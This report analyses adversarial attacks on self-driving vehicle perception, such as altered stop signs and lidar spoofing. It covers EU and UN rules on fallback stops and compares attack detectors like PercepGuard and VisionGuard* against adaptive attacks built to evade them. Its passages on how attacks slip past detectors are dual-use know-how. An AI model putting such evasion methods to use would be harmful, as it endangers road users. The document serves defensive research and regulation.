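# Attack detection and minimal-risk manoeuvres as a robustness requirement for vehicle perception

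## What would it mean to require detection and a safe stop?

An automated driving system is the hardware and software that together do all the driving within the conditions they were designed for. These conditions, called the operational design domain, can include road types, weather and time of day. The engineering society SAE grades automation from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, which carmakers already sell widely, a person must watch the road throughout. At Level 4, the level of driverless taxis, the system drives alone inside its operational design domain, so no driver is ready to take over if something goes wrong.

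Most of these systems work as a chain. Cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) collect raw signals. Perception software, built largely on deep neural networks, turns the signals into a description of the surroundings, such as a pedestrian on the left or a red light ahead. Localisation places the vehicle on a map, prediction estimates where other road users are heading, planning chooses a path and a speed, and control converts the plan into steering, throttle and braking. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) report in *SoK*, a survey of attacks on these components, that industry prefers this modular layout because engineers can debug it and write safety rules into it. In this layout, planning acts on whatever description it receives. If a stop sign is missing from the description and no map supplies it, the planner will not stop the vehicle for it.

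### Perception attacks and the altered stop sign

Suppose a self-driving car is on a straight urban road, approaching a junction where someone has put a printed sticker on the stop sign. A human driver would still recognise the sign, but the car may misclassify it. *Artificial Intelligence in Automated Driving* (2022), a brief from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), shows a test in which one sticker led a recognition system to classify a stop sign as an "end of speed limit" sign.

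This is a perception attack, a deliberate change to the scene or to the sensor signals that makes a vehicle perceive its surroundings wrongly. Researchers distinguish hiding attacks, in which perception misses a real object, from appearing attacks, in which it reports an object that does not exist. The JRC sticker caused a third kind of error, in which perception mislabelled a real sign. Besides stickers, Shen and colleagues list attacks that use odd-shaped objects on the road, light shone into cameras, and false lidar, radar or satellite-positioning signals. Breaking into the car's computers or corrupting its training data can cause similar errors, but those are separate problems with different remedies.

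In *Cybersecurity Challenges in the Uptake of Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Driving* (2021), Dede, Naydenov and colleagues wrote that the evidence for the danger of attacks on vehicle perception consisted of theoretical analysis and experiments in laboratories and controlled environments. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested three published hiding attacks on four commercial car models in a rooftop car park. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and attack, 28 had no effect. The other two defeated the stop-sign function of the same car model in every run. The tests ran in sunshine at 5 mph, on driver-assistance functions that display signs to a driver, so they are weak evidence about driverless cars at traffic speed. However, they show that an attack made without knowledge of a product's internals can defeat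 it completely, although most such attacks fail.

### The stop as a fallback

A fallback is what a driving system does when it can no longer drive normally. The fallback at issue here is the minimal-risk manoeuvre (MRM), which Article 2 of the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the regulation governing the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, defines as one aimed at "minimising risks in traffic by stopping the vehicle in a safe condition". The manoeuvre should bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition (MRC), defined as a "stable and stopped state of the vehicle that reduces the risk of a crash". An amendment of March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), changed three other definitions in the article but not these two.

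Both definitions require the vehicle to stop but do not specify where, and a car that stops in a live traffic lane is not necessarily safe. Designers can also use fallbacks other than stopping. The 2022 regulation has a broader term, "control strategy", which also covers temporary speed limits, collision avoidance and help from a remote operator. Whether the law requires a vehicle to make the manoeuvre under attack is a separate question that now also involves the UN regulation on automated driving systems, which the UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted in June 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

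### Two ways to write the requirement

A regulator or manufacturer who wants protection against the altered sign can write the demand in two ways. Both begin by stating a class of attacks, because no system can withstand every conceivable change to the world. (An attacker can always saw the sign off its post.)

Under a correct-perception requirement, the perception system must give the right output for every attack in a given class. If *x* is a scene, *y* its true description, *f* the perception system and *A* the class of attacks, then *f(a(x)) = y* must hold for every attack *a* in *A*. For example, the car must recognise a stop sign with any sticker in the class on it.

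Under a correct-or-alarm requirement, the car may misread the sign as long as it detects the manipulation in time and brings itself to a safe state. This requires a detector, a component that checks at run time whether someone is manipulating perception and raises an alarm if so. Formally, for every *a* in *A*, either *f(a(x)) = y*, or the detector raises an alarm within a time *T* that leaves time for a safe response, and the vehicle then makes that response.

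| Outcome | At the junction | Correct-perception requirement | Correct-or-alarm requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, no alarm | The car recognises the sign and stops at the line | Permits | Permits |
| Alarm under attack | The car misreads the altered sign, raises an alarm in time and falls back | Forbids | Permits |
| Silent failure | The car misreads the altered sign, raises no alarm and drives into the junction | Forbids | Forbids |
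| False alarm | The sign is clean, but the car raises an alarm and stops | Does not address | Permits, unless a separate limit applies |

An alarm that arrives too late for a safe response violates the correct-or-alarm requirement, just as a silent failure does. The last row shows a loophole, because a car that raises an alarm at every sign satisfies the requirement as worded but is useless. To be meaningful, the requirement also needs a limit on false alarms, whereas a correct-perception requirement needs only the ordinary demand that the car also perceive clean scenes well.

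Computer scientists have built systems of both kinds. *ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) aims for correct perception. It covers parts of the image to blot out an adversarial patch of unknown shape, size and position, then runs an ordinary object detector on what remains. For particular objects, its certification procedure proves that the system will find the object whatever an attacker within the stated class does. *DetectorGuard* (Xiang and Mittal, 2021) takes the other approach, proving that for certified objects the system "either detects the object or triggers an alert". This kind of proof is called certified detection, meaning that every attack in the stated class either fails or sets off the alarm.

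DetectorGuard shows how much a guarantee depends on the stated class of attacks. The attacker may change pixels at will, but only within one region small enough that a person can still recognise the object. That region may be on the object, near it or far from it. Detecting part of the object under attack counts as success. The proof covers attacks that hide objects but not those that cause wrong labels, because Xiang and Mittal reason that a car which mistakes another car for a pedestrian will still stop for it. That reasoning does not apply to the JRC's sticker, where the system found the sign but misread it. Xiang and Mittal acknowledge that labels matter for traffic signs and suggest passing the detected sign to a second, robust classifier. Their guarantee also covers only single images and ends at the alert, so the timing of the alarm and the vehicle's response must be specified separately.

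Both forms can appear in the same analysis. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, ran a hazard analysis and a security threat analysis of the same camera-based perception module. Their safety goal for deliberate manipulation is that perception models be robust to it, which requires correct perception. But they list detection alongside robust training as treatments for an attacker who places a crafted object in the scene. A manufacturer who followed the analysis could therefore install a working detector and still miss the safety goal as worded.

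### What to count

The detection rate is the share of attacks that raise an alarm, so it means little without a definition of one attack. Cameras deliver many images, or frames, per second, and a researcher can score a detector on each frame or on each encounter, meaning one complete approach to one altered sign. The two methods can give very different detection rates.

For a safety requirement, it is sensible to judge both attacks and detectors over a whole encounter with a sign, because results for single frames can be misleading. Three of the four car models that Wang and colleagues tested keep a sign in memory once they have recognised it, even if it is shown for one second and then removed for a minute, and drop it only when the car has passed the spot. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack must succeed at every moment when the car could recognise it. Wang and colleagues give the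 example of an attack that works in half of all frames, which would never hide a real sign but would always make the car detect a false one. Shen and colleagues tested three published attacks with high frame-by-frame success rates by driving a simulated car towards altered stop signs at 10 to 30 mph in varied light and weather. Because the tracking software kept the sign in memory from earlier frames, two of the attacks never made the car miss its stop, and the third did so only at 10 mph.

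Detection latency is the time from the start of a manipulation to the alarm. With a sticker, the clock starts when the altered sign comes into the camera's view. Some invented but plausible numbers show why latency belongs in the requirement. Suppose the sign comes into view at a distance *d* of 50 metres, and the car, travelling at speed *v*, can brake at a steady rate *b* of 3 metres per second squared. Ignoring the delay between alarm and brakes, the alarm must come within

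*T = d/v − v/(2b)*

if the car is to stop before the junction. At 20 mph that allows about 4.1 seconds. At 30 mph it allows about 1.5.

If the car's camera takes 20 frames a second, it captures roughly 75 frames in a 30 mph approach. A detector that flags only the last 30 has a detection rate of 40% per frame and 100% per encounter. Its latency is about 2.25 seconds, so the car stops some ten metres past the line. At 20 mph, the car would have ample room to stop with the same latency. Harder braking would also stop it in time, at some risk to whoever is driving behind.

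A false alarm is an alarm raised when there is no attack, and a false stop is a stop or other fallback caused by a false alarm. The unit matters here too, because a rate that looks low per frame can be high per hour. If the same detector wrongly flags one clean frame in a thousand, it flags 72 frames in every hour of ordinary driving. Designers can keep false alarms from becoming false stops by waiting for several suspicious frames in a row, but waiting adds latency. EU rules already tolerate a little doubt of this kind in one setting, low-speed automated parking. Under the 2026 amendment, a parking car that only seems to have left its operational design domain, for example because of a brief positioning error, may continue once the system has confirmed its position. A car approaching a junction at 30 mph has much less time for such a check.

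### Why engineers like it, and what it depends on

Vehicles already handle broken parts this way. Engineers accept that a camera cable can fail, so a monitor detects when images stop arriving and the system falls back. The EU's 2022 regulation requires manufacturers to describe their principles for handling failures and their fallback strategy, including the minimal-risk manoeuvre. A correct-or-alarm requirement would add manipulated perception to the things a vehicle must detect and respond to, using systems it must have anyway.

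Detection can also preserve more accuracy on ordinary images. Xiang and Mittal note that image classifiers with proven resistance to patches were much less accurate on such images, with the best losing more than 20 percentage points on a standard test set. They kept the loss on clean images below 1% by using such a classifier only to cross-check an ordinary detector and raise alerts. Research on vehicle defences also leans towards detection. Of the nine defences that Shen and colleagues catalogued, six aim to detect attacks and three aim to make perception withstand them.

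Attacks differ from faults in two ways, however. The regulation defines a fault as an abnormal condition that can cause a failure, and a camera viewing a doctored sign has none. Every part works as designed, but the output is wrong. More importantly, an attacker, unlike a broken cable, can respond to the monitor. In an adaptive attack, the attacker uses knowledge of the detector to try to deceive perception without setting off the alarm. At the junction, that means a sticker that hides the sign and also gets past the detector. Only three of the eight defence papers in the survey by Shen and colleagues tested against adaptive attacks.

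A correct-or-alarm requirement therefore protects people only if attacks are detectable, the fallback is safe, false stops are rare, and attackers gain little by causing stops.

The detector has to catch adaptive attacks, which are designed to evade it, early enough for the vehicle to stop safely. A detector that recognises only known adversarial stickers, or recognises new ones too late, still allows the silent failures that the requirement forbids.

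The fallback is not obviously safe, because the car must stop using perception it has just flagged as untrustworthy. Pavlitska and colleagues point out that at Level 4 and above, there is no driver to take over. A car whose camera has misread a sign may still detect the lane markings well enough to pull over, but false lidar signals could leave it unable to tell whether the space beside it is empty.

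False stops have to be rare relative to attacks, which are probably very rare on any given road. Even a good detector could therefore cause far more stops at clean signs than at altered ones, and each false stop puts a stationary vehicle in front of traffic that does not expect it.

Some attackers want the car to stop. Shen and colleagues describe published attacks that use a phantom obstacle or a permanent false red light to leave a vehicle stuck, delaying its passengers and blocking the road. In the work they surveyed, which runs to early 2022, no one had yet tried to trigger a fallback deliberately. Doing so would be a denial-of-service attack, which aims to make the vehicle stop or become unusable rather than to make it misperceive unnoticed. It could also be easier than hiding a sign from the vehicle, since a sticker would only need to set off the attack detector.

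## Do vehicle rules already require it?

EU law already requires a driverless vehicle to detect its own failures and to stop when a failure prevents it from driving. But a system can misread an altered sign even when every component works, so the misreading probably does not count as a failure. Other provisions may cover altered signs, but they require different things, and none clearly amounts to a correct-or-alarm requirement.

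### The duty to detect failures and stop

Vehicle makers in the EU need type approval, which means a national authority must certify a vehicle design before the maker can sell it. The European Commission's 2022 regulation sets the technical requirements for driverless vehicles. It covers vehicles that serve a predefined area or run a fixed route, and automated valet parking. The Commission's March 2026 amendment opened valet parking to mass production, but for the other uses a maker may still register only 1,500 vehicles of one type per year in the EU. The amendment did not change the performance requirements in Annex II, which are discussed below.

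Under point 4.1 of Annex II, the driving system must detect malfunctioning behaviour and respond to it. It must diagnose its own faults and check whether it can still perform the whole driving task. If a fault does not significantly affect its performance, the system need only respond safely. If a failure prevents it from driving, the system must perform a minimal-risk manoeuvre (point 4.1.2.2).

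During that manoeuvre the vehicle must come to a standstill in the "safest possible place", given the traffic and the road, and should aim to brake no harder than 4 metres per second squared (point 5.1). The braking limit matters when an alarm comes late. Take again the invented case of a car that first sees an altered stop sign from 50 metres away at 30 mph. Braking at 4 instead of 3 metres per second squared gives the detector about 2 seconds to raise the alarm, up from 1.5. A detector with a latency of 2.25 seconds would still leave the car almost three metres past the line. To stop in time, the car would have to brake at about 4.5, and point 5.1 permits harder braking only after a severe failure. (A separate provision covers emergency braking to avoid a collision, but a car that has misread the sign may not know that a collision is likely.)

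Once stopped, the vehicle may move off only after its self-checks, or an operator on board or at a remote site, confirm that the cause of the manoeuvre has gone (point 5.3). Self-checks work well for a fault such as a loose cable. If the cause was a sticker on a sign, they would find nothing wrong with the cameras and computers, even though the sticker was still there. A person would probably have to look at the scene and decide. The remote operator may not drive the vehicle but can ask it to creep to a better spot nearby at up to 6 km/h.

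The regulation also requires the vehicle to record the time and position of each minimal-risk manoeuvre and, where appropriate, the reason for it. An authority with access to these records could count the manoeuvres and look for ones triggered by false alarms. Missed attacks would be harder to count, because a car that misreads a sign and crosses the junction without braking hard or hitting anything may record nothing.

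### Is an altered sign a failure?

The answer depends on which part of Annex II an authority applies.

| Provision of Annex II | Does it cover an altered sign? | What it demands |
|---|---|---|
| 4.1.2.2, failures | Probably not | A minimal-risk manoeuvre |
| 4.1, malfunctioning behaviour | Arguable | Detection and some response |
| 7.1, functional and operational safety | Probably, as a missed or false detection | Overall risk no higher than with manual driving |
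| 2.1, critical scenarios | Yes, if the attack is reasonably foreseeable | Continued safe driving |
| 3.1.5, leaving the operational design domain | Only if the manufacturer excludes such signs | A minimal-risk manoeuvre |
| 8.1, cybersecurity | Doubtful | Protection from unauthorised access |

The regulation defines a failure as the end of a component's or system's intended behaviour because of a hardware or software fault. A neural network's vulnerability to stickers is hard to call abnormal, because it is present in every copy from the factory and is common in networks of this kind. One could still argue that it is a software fault, but the duty to stop in point 4.1.2.2 probably does not apply.

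The broader term "malfunctioning behaviour" could cover the misreading of an altered sign, but the regulation's separate category of operational safety seems to fit better. Malfunctioning behaviour includes any "unintended behaviour" of a component with respect to its design intent. A sign recogniser that labels a stop sign as the end of a speed limit is not doing what it was designed to do, so on this reading the car must detect the error and respond, though not necessarily by stopping. Operational safety covers hazards that arise "without system faults", and the regulation's own example is a false or missed detection, which closely matches the altered sign.

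The standard there is much looser. A manufacturer must show that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, meaning that its overall risk must not exceed that of a manually driven vehicle in a comparable service. Suppose, with invented numbers, that human drivers have ten serious crashes per 100 million kilometres on certain routes and a driverless fleet has six. If perception attacks add one more because the fleet's cars detect none of the altered signs they meet, the total is seven and the fleet still passes. A correct-or-alarm requirement would forbid each of those silent failures, however safe the fleet is on average.

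Point 2.1 is stricter because the system must be able to handle all reasonably foreseeable critical scenarios, including rare edge cases and "operational insufficiencies". The Commission's own research centre, the JRC, published a test of a misread stop sign in 2022, so a manufacturer would struggle to argue that the attack was unforeseeable. But point 2.1 requires the vehicle to perform the driving task in such a scenario, with emergency braking or steering where necessary. That makes it closer to a requirement for correct perception, even if the vehicle can meet it using a map or another sensor.

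The rules on the operational design domain come closest to a correct-or-alarm requirement. Manufacturers set the domain's conditions themselves, and the vehicle must detect when one of them no longer holds. When it reaches the domain's boundary, it must make a minimal-risk manoeuvre, even if nothing is faulty. If a manufacturer declared that its vehicle operates only where road signs are intact, it would have to build a vehicle that recognises tampering and stops. But the conditions that Annex II lists for recognition are matters such as rain, fog, light and lane markings, and a manufacturer has little reason to declare a condition that its vehicle cannot reliably check.

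### Is it a cyberattack?

Point 8.1 requires protection from unauthorised access in accordance with UN Regulation 155 on vehicle cybersecurity. Someone who puts a sticker on a sign does not gain access to the car, so point 8.1 as worded does not cover this attack.

UN Regulation 155 itself is broader. It requires manufacturers to take measures to detect and prevent cyberattacks on their vehicles, and it describes cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical and electronic components. Its annex of threats includes fake satellite-positioning messages and manipulation of the information a sensor collects, such as using a magnet to tamper with a gearbox sensor. The magnet is a useful precedent because the attacker deceives a working sensor from outside without touching any software. A laser aimed at a lidar is similar. A sticker on a sign is less similar, because the attacker changes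 only the scene in front of the camera. Manufacturers must consider relevant threats beyond those in the annex, so an approval authority could insist that they assess altered signs, but the text does not clearly oblige the authority to do so.

Even if UN Regulation 155 applies, the kind of detection it requires would not protect a car at a junction, which would need the alarm within about two seconds. Much of the duty falls on the manufacturer, which must monitor its vehicles for attacks, analyse them and deal with threats within a reasonable time. An analyst who noticed a week later that several cars had misread the same sign would be contributing to that duty. The regulation also does not require a vehicle to stop when it detects an attack.

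UN Regulation 157, on automated lane keeping systems, covers cars that drive themselves in a motorway lane while a driver stays available. These systems can ask the driver to take over and must make a minimal-risk manoeuvre if the driver does not respond. The regulation also appears to require robustness, since it provides that cyberattacks must not impair the system's effectiveness. But manufacturers demonstrate this by complying with UN Regulation 155, so the uncertainty about stickers under that regulation applies here too.

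### How the standards divide the problem

Engineers rely on international standards for much of the detail that regulations leave out. The older vehicle-safety standard, ISO 26262, covers hazards from faults in electrical and electronic systems. ISO 21448, published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a fault, for example when a camera works as designed but misses a pedestrian in low sun. The altered sign also creates a hazard without a fault, but ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats.

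ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity engineering, sets out how a manufacturer should identify threats, rate their risk and decide how to treat them, without prescribing particular technologies. A team that follows it might choose an attack detector, a more robust network or a second sensor, or might accept the risk. ISO/PAS 8800, from 2024, adds guidance on safety for AI in road vehicles and covers errors in the output of AI components, including those that occur when no hardware is broken.

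The division by cause is awkward for perception. If a wet leaf covers part of a stop sign and the car misreads it, the problem falls under ISO 21448, but if a person covers the same part with a sticker of the same shape and colour, it looks like a matter for the security team. The image, the misreading and the danger at the junction are the same in both cases. If a manufacturer keeps the two analyses apart, each team could leave the problem to the other. A joint analysis like that of Pavlitska and colleagues avoids this.

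### The AI Act names the attack but does not apply directly

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, describes the problem more precisely than the vehicle rules do. For high-risk AI systems it requires, where appropriate, "measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for attacks", including attacks that use inputs designed to make a model err. A sticker that fools a sign recogniser is one example of such an input. The article also mentions fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust. Together, these passages contain both parts of a correct-or-alarm requirement, but the article does not combine them into one duty, and detection is only one of several measures it lists.

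But Article 15 does not apply directly to vehicles that need EU type approval. Instead, the Act amends the vehicle legislation to require the Commission to take the requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes new rules on automated driving. The Commission used the same rule-making power for its 2022 regulation. Article 15 could therefore shape a later version of Annex II, and the Commission would decide how much of the article to carry over. The recitals of the March 2026 amendment, which give the Commission's reasons for the change, do not mention the AI Act.

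### The UN rules of 2026

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle-rules forum, WP.29, adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reported. One version, UN Regulation 185, is for countries that recognise one another's vehicle approvals, and the other, Global Technical Regulation 26, is for a separate group that includes the United States.

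UN Regulation 185 is not yet in force. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the parties object within six months of 30 July 2026, so the earliest it could enter into force is the end of January 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The global regulation binds manufacturers only where a country writes it into national law. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, explains in *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) that each party should begin that process but can decline by giving written notice of the reason.

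Both versions rely on a safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough to enter the market (Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). According to the session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative told WP.29 in March 2026 that the drafts depend more on this argument, the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring after sale than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria".

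The new rules call the state that a fallback should reach a mitigated risk condition. They specify when a vehicle must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or what the end state is, according to a guidance proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The vehicle should end up fully stopped with the parking brake on, which could be in its lane, on the shoulder, after leaving the motorway or in the nearest parking spot. An SAE proposal described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) adds that a vehicle that has left its operational design domain must aim to stop in a safe location and obey traffic rules. Both documents leave a good deal to the manufacturer's judgement.

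Paragraph 6.1.2.3 of UN Regulation 185 concerns unreasonable disruption of traffic, so it bears on false stops. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a British proposal on how to interpret it. Under the proposal, normal interaction with traffic does not breach the paragraph, even when other drivers have to adjust their speed. Examples are joining from a slip road, slowing for traffic lights and waiting to turn across oncoming traffic. A car that stops in its lane because its detector has wrongly flagged a clean sign is doing none of these. A correct-or-alarm requirement needs a limit on false alarms, and an authority could use this paragraph as that limit. The proposal, as summarised, does not specify how many stops would be unreasonable, so authorities might judge the same vehicle differently.

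Manufacturers must also report when a system fails to reach a mitigated risk condition "when necessary". In a proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE interprets this duty narrowly, so that it does not apply if the vehicle stops in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with other road users on the way. A false stop in a fast lane would then count as a successful fallback. A silent failure is harder to classify because the vehicle never attempts a fallback. Whether a fallback was "necessary" depends on whether the manufacturer judges by what the vehicle detected or by what was on the road.

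These readings are provisional because they come from proposals for a guidance document, which explains the rules without adding duties and which WP.29 may adopt in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Most of the proposals also date from April and May, before the final text. GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026) lists changes to the fallback requirements among the last revisions before the vote.

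Manufacturers could voluntarily adopt a correct-or-alarm requirement by claiming in the safety case that their vehicle either reads altered signs correctly or detects them in time to stop. Under another guidance proposal that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, assessors choosing their own tests may consider the manufacturer's safety claims, and may test inside, at the edge of or outside the operational design domain. They could then test the claim on a track or in simulation. But a manufacturer that makes no claim about attacks may face no such test.

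### No required detection rate

UN Regulations 155 and 157, Article 15 of the AI Act and the performance requirements in the EU's 2022 regulation set no minimum detection rate for perception attacks, no maximum alarm latency and no maximum false-alarm rate for attack detectors. The published summaries of the 2026 UN rules contain no such figures either, and fixed thresholds would fit poorly with rules based on a safety case.

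The EU's new tests for valet parking come closest to checking how a vehicle handles unreliable perception. Under the European Commission's 2026 amendment, a tester covers a sensor while the car is moving, cuts a sensor's data connection, and places objects in the car's path that are hard for its sensors to detect, such as ones with weak contrast. These tests remove information or make it harder to obtain, but none of them involves feeding false information to a working sensor. However, the approval authority sets the pass and fail criteria and can require extra scenarios from within the operational design domain. If a parking system navigates by wall markers, for example, the authority might reasonably ask for a test in which one has been moved.

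*Towards Audit Requirements for AI-based Systems in Mobility Applications* (2023), co-written by staff of Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, argues that UN Regulation 155 and ISO 26262 do not address the problems specific to AI. It proposes 50 technical requirements and good practices, and tests three of them in an audit of a traffic-sign recogniser. Dede and colleagues, writing for the EU's cybersecurity agency and Joint Research Centre, recommended in 2021 that manufacturers validate their AI models and data systematically and prepare to handle security incidents involving AI. These recommendations concern how manufacturers work, and a manufacturer could follow them without committing to a particular detection rate.

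The working group behind the UN rules has asked for authority to draft at least two rounds of amendments, with intermediate proposals due by January 2028 and final ones by January 2029, according to GlobalAutoRegs. GlobalAutoRegs's summary of the group's future topics includes remote assistance, connectivity, monitoring after sale and the requirements for safety cases. It does not list deceived perception separately, so a government that wanted a correct-or-alarm requirement in these amendments would have to propose it, perhaps as something every safety case must address.

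## How do attack detectors for vehicles work, and how well?

Because no vehicle rule sets a detection rate, the available figures come from researchers who build detectors and then attack them. Most of these detectors check whether the car's perception contradicts other information. For example, a sticker can change how a car labels a stop sign, but not the sign's position, its eight sides or its entry on a map, so a detector can compare the label with one of these. Other detectors compare the camera image, or the activity inside the neural network, with what clean images normally produce. An attacker evades a detector by deceiving perception without changing what that detector checks, so each type misses different attacks.

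### Does the object move as it should?

Man, Muller and colleagues, in *That Person Moves Like A Car* (2023), built a detector called PercepGuard that checks whether an object moves like the thing it has been labelled as. A vehicle's object detector draws a labelled box around each object, and tracking software links the boxes from frame to frame into a track. PercepGuard feeds the position, height and width of each box into a small recurrent neural network, which processes the sequence step by step and keeps a summary of earlier steps. The network classifies the object from the track alone, without the image. If its classification differs from the label after a minimum number of frames, PercepGuard raises an alarm. For example, if an attacker makes the car in front look like a person to the camera, its box is still wide, in the middle of the view and keeping pace with traffic, so the network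 classifies it as a car, which doesn't match the label "person".

On BDD100K, a public collection of driving videos, PercepGuard wrongly flagged 5% of clean tracks. Man and colleagues then digitally added patches to the videos to make cars register as people. PercepGuard caught at least 99.6% of the attacks that ignored the detector. Adaptive attacks, which also tried to reshape the box, reduced that to 98.7% for the smallest patch and 85.7% for the largest. Giving the network the vehicle's own speed and its speed relative to the object raised the rate to 99.4%, since a pedestrian is unlikely to keep up with a car at 30 mph. This version was tested in a simulator, where it wrongly flagged about 8% of clean tracks. Man and colleagues summarise their results as 99% detection of adaptive attacks with 5% false alarms, but the first figure comes from the simulator and the second from BDD100K.

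PercepGuard was also tested on real vehicles, with attack patches displayed by a monitor on the back of the vehicle in front or a projector in the one behind. It detected 43 of 45 attacks in a car park and on a street on campus. Both misses happened at 2 mph, when a car moves no faster than a pedestrian. It caught all the physical adaptive attacks, partly because the displayed patches made the bounding boxes jump about more than in simulation.

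PercepGuard needs about five frames, which Man and colleagues convert to 0.17 seconds at 30 frames a second. But their videos had five frames a second, so those five frames spanned 0.8 seconds. At 30 frames a second, five frames would show about a sixth as much movement, which may not be enough to tell a car from a pedestrian.

Lidar allows a similar check. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021), one of the earlier examples, describes 3D-TC2, a detector that predicts from earlier scans where objects should be and looks for ones that do not fit. It detected false cars with a 98% success rate and 91% recall, running 41 times a second. The paper left smaller objects for later work.

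Since 2023, other researchers have found several attacks that PercepGuard misses. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) reports a re-test on 147 attacked tracks in which cars were misidentified as pedestrians. PercepGuard's F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are genuine, was 0.781 out of a possible 1. The rates that Man and colleagues published would give a score of about 0.97 on equal numbers of clean and attacked tracks.

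PercepGuard is much worse at detecting attacks that don't change an object's label. *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (2024) describes an attack that slightly moves the bounding boxes around another vehicle, so that the car mispredicts where that vehicle is going. PercepGuard flagged 4 of 400 attacked scenes. *FlyTrap* (2025) describes an attack on systems that follow a chosen target by camera, with a version designed to keep the target's apparent movement plausible. PercepGuard detected 2.8% of these attacks, less than the 5% of clean tracks it flags by mistake. Following a target is a different task from driving, so unfamiliar data may explain part of the drop.

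*Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* (2026) shows how an attack can be consistent over time without moving parts. A fixed pattern makes an object's apparent position drift smoothly as the viewing angle changes, and in the paper's case study this causes the approaching car to brake unnecessarily. A detector that looks for sudden jumps in position would find little to flag.

### The altered stop sign, from first sighting to alarm

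PercepGuard would probably not detect the sticker on the stop sign. A stop sign and an "end of speed limit" sign both stand still at the roadside, so their tracks are similar. The simulator version of PercepGuard also puts all traffic signs in one class.

Another temporal check looks for a label that changes. *Enhancing LLM-based Autonomous Driving Agents to Mitigate Perception Attacks* (2024) describes a case study in which a driving agent based on a large language model sees a stop sign for three frames, then detects the inconsistency when an attacker changes the sign's label to a speed limit. But a sticker is on the sign from the start, so the car may misread the sign from the first frame, and the check would then have no change to detect. If the car does read the sign correctly for a moment, a sign memory like those Wang and colleagues found might make it stop without any detector.

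A detector from Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues (2023), in *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data*, suits the sticker better. Called VisionGuard*, it tests each image separately and then takes a vote over time. For each image *x*, it makes a brighter copy *x′* and runs the sign classifier on both. The classifier's output *g* is a list of probabilities, one per type of sign. Brightening should barely affect the result for a clean sign, but labels caused by stickers tend to be fragile. VisionGuard* measures the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence *D*, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, and flags the image if

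*min[D(g(x), g(x′)), D(g(x′), g(x))] > τ*

where *τ* is a threshold that the designer chooses. It raises an alarm when at least half the images in a recent window are suspicious.

In the earlier example, the car approaches at 30 mph, the sign comes into view at 50 metres, and the camera takes 20 frames a second. Suppose the window is ten frames long and the detector flags every frame. Five flags are enough for an alarm. The fifth frame comes 0.2 seconds after the first, and checking it takes about 0.02 seconds. By then the car has travelled 3 metres, and it can stop at the line in the remaining 47 metres by braking at less than 2 metres per second squared.

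That assumes the detector works at 50 metres, but the test videos began about 15 metres from the sign. If it works only from there, the alarm comes 2.8 seconds after the first sighting, with 12 metres to go. Braking at 3 metres per second squared, the car would stop about 18 metres past the line. Even an instant alarm at 15 metres would require braking at 6 metres per second squared, well above the EU regulation's target of 4. At 20 mph, a detector with the same 15-metre range would let the car stop almost exactly at the line.

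In the videos, VisionGuard* flagged 97.3% of single frames of altered stop signs, and 99.8% with a ten-frame vote. It wrongly flagged clean signs more often than it missed altered ones, with false alarms on 12.6% of single frames, 11.4% with the ten-frame vote and 7% when it used all the earlier frames in the video.

Voting should have helped more than this. Kaur and colleagues prove that a vote over *L* frames is more accurate than a single frame, whose accuracy is *p*, if *p* is above one half, errors in different frames are independent and

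*L > 2[ln 2 − ln(1 − p)] / (2p − 1)²*

For the 87.4% accuracy on clean stop signs, the formula gives about ten frames. (The paper's worked examples give half as many frames as its formula.) But if the errors were independent, a ten-frame vote would wrongly flag fewer than 1% of clean frames, not 11.4%. The errors evidently cluster, as expected when the same glare or shadow affects many frames in a row. A longer window therefore adds latency but removes fewer false alarms than it would if the errors were independent.

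Voting can make a weak detector worse. Kaur and colleagues also tested a detector that smooths the image and checks whether the label changes. It flagged 34% of single frames of altered speed-limit signs, but only 11.2% after a vote over all earlier frames, because the correct flags were usually in the minority.

### Do the sensors agree?

A vehicle can also compare simultaneous readings from different sensors. *PhyScout* (Xu, Deng and colleagues, 2024) uses the camera to check the other sensors and the perception software. It picks out distinctive points in the image, such as corners and edges, and works out their 3D positions from successive frames. It then uses the vehicle's position and surroundings, as reported by the driving software, to predict where the points should appear next, and measures the error between the prediction and the image.

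PhyScout's decision rule depends on the attack. If false positioning signals indicate that the car is drifting sideways, the points appear in the wrong places and the error exceeds a threshold. If an obstacle disappears from the software's output, PhyScout raises an alarm when the obstacle's points remain in the image and the error stays low. It likewise treats a label as wrong if it changes from "car" to "bird" while the object's points stay the same.

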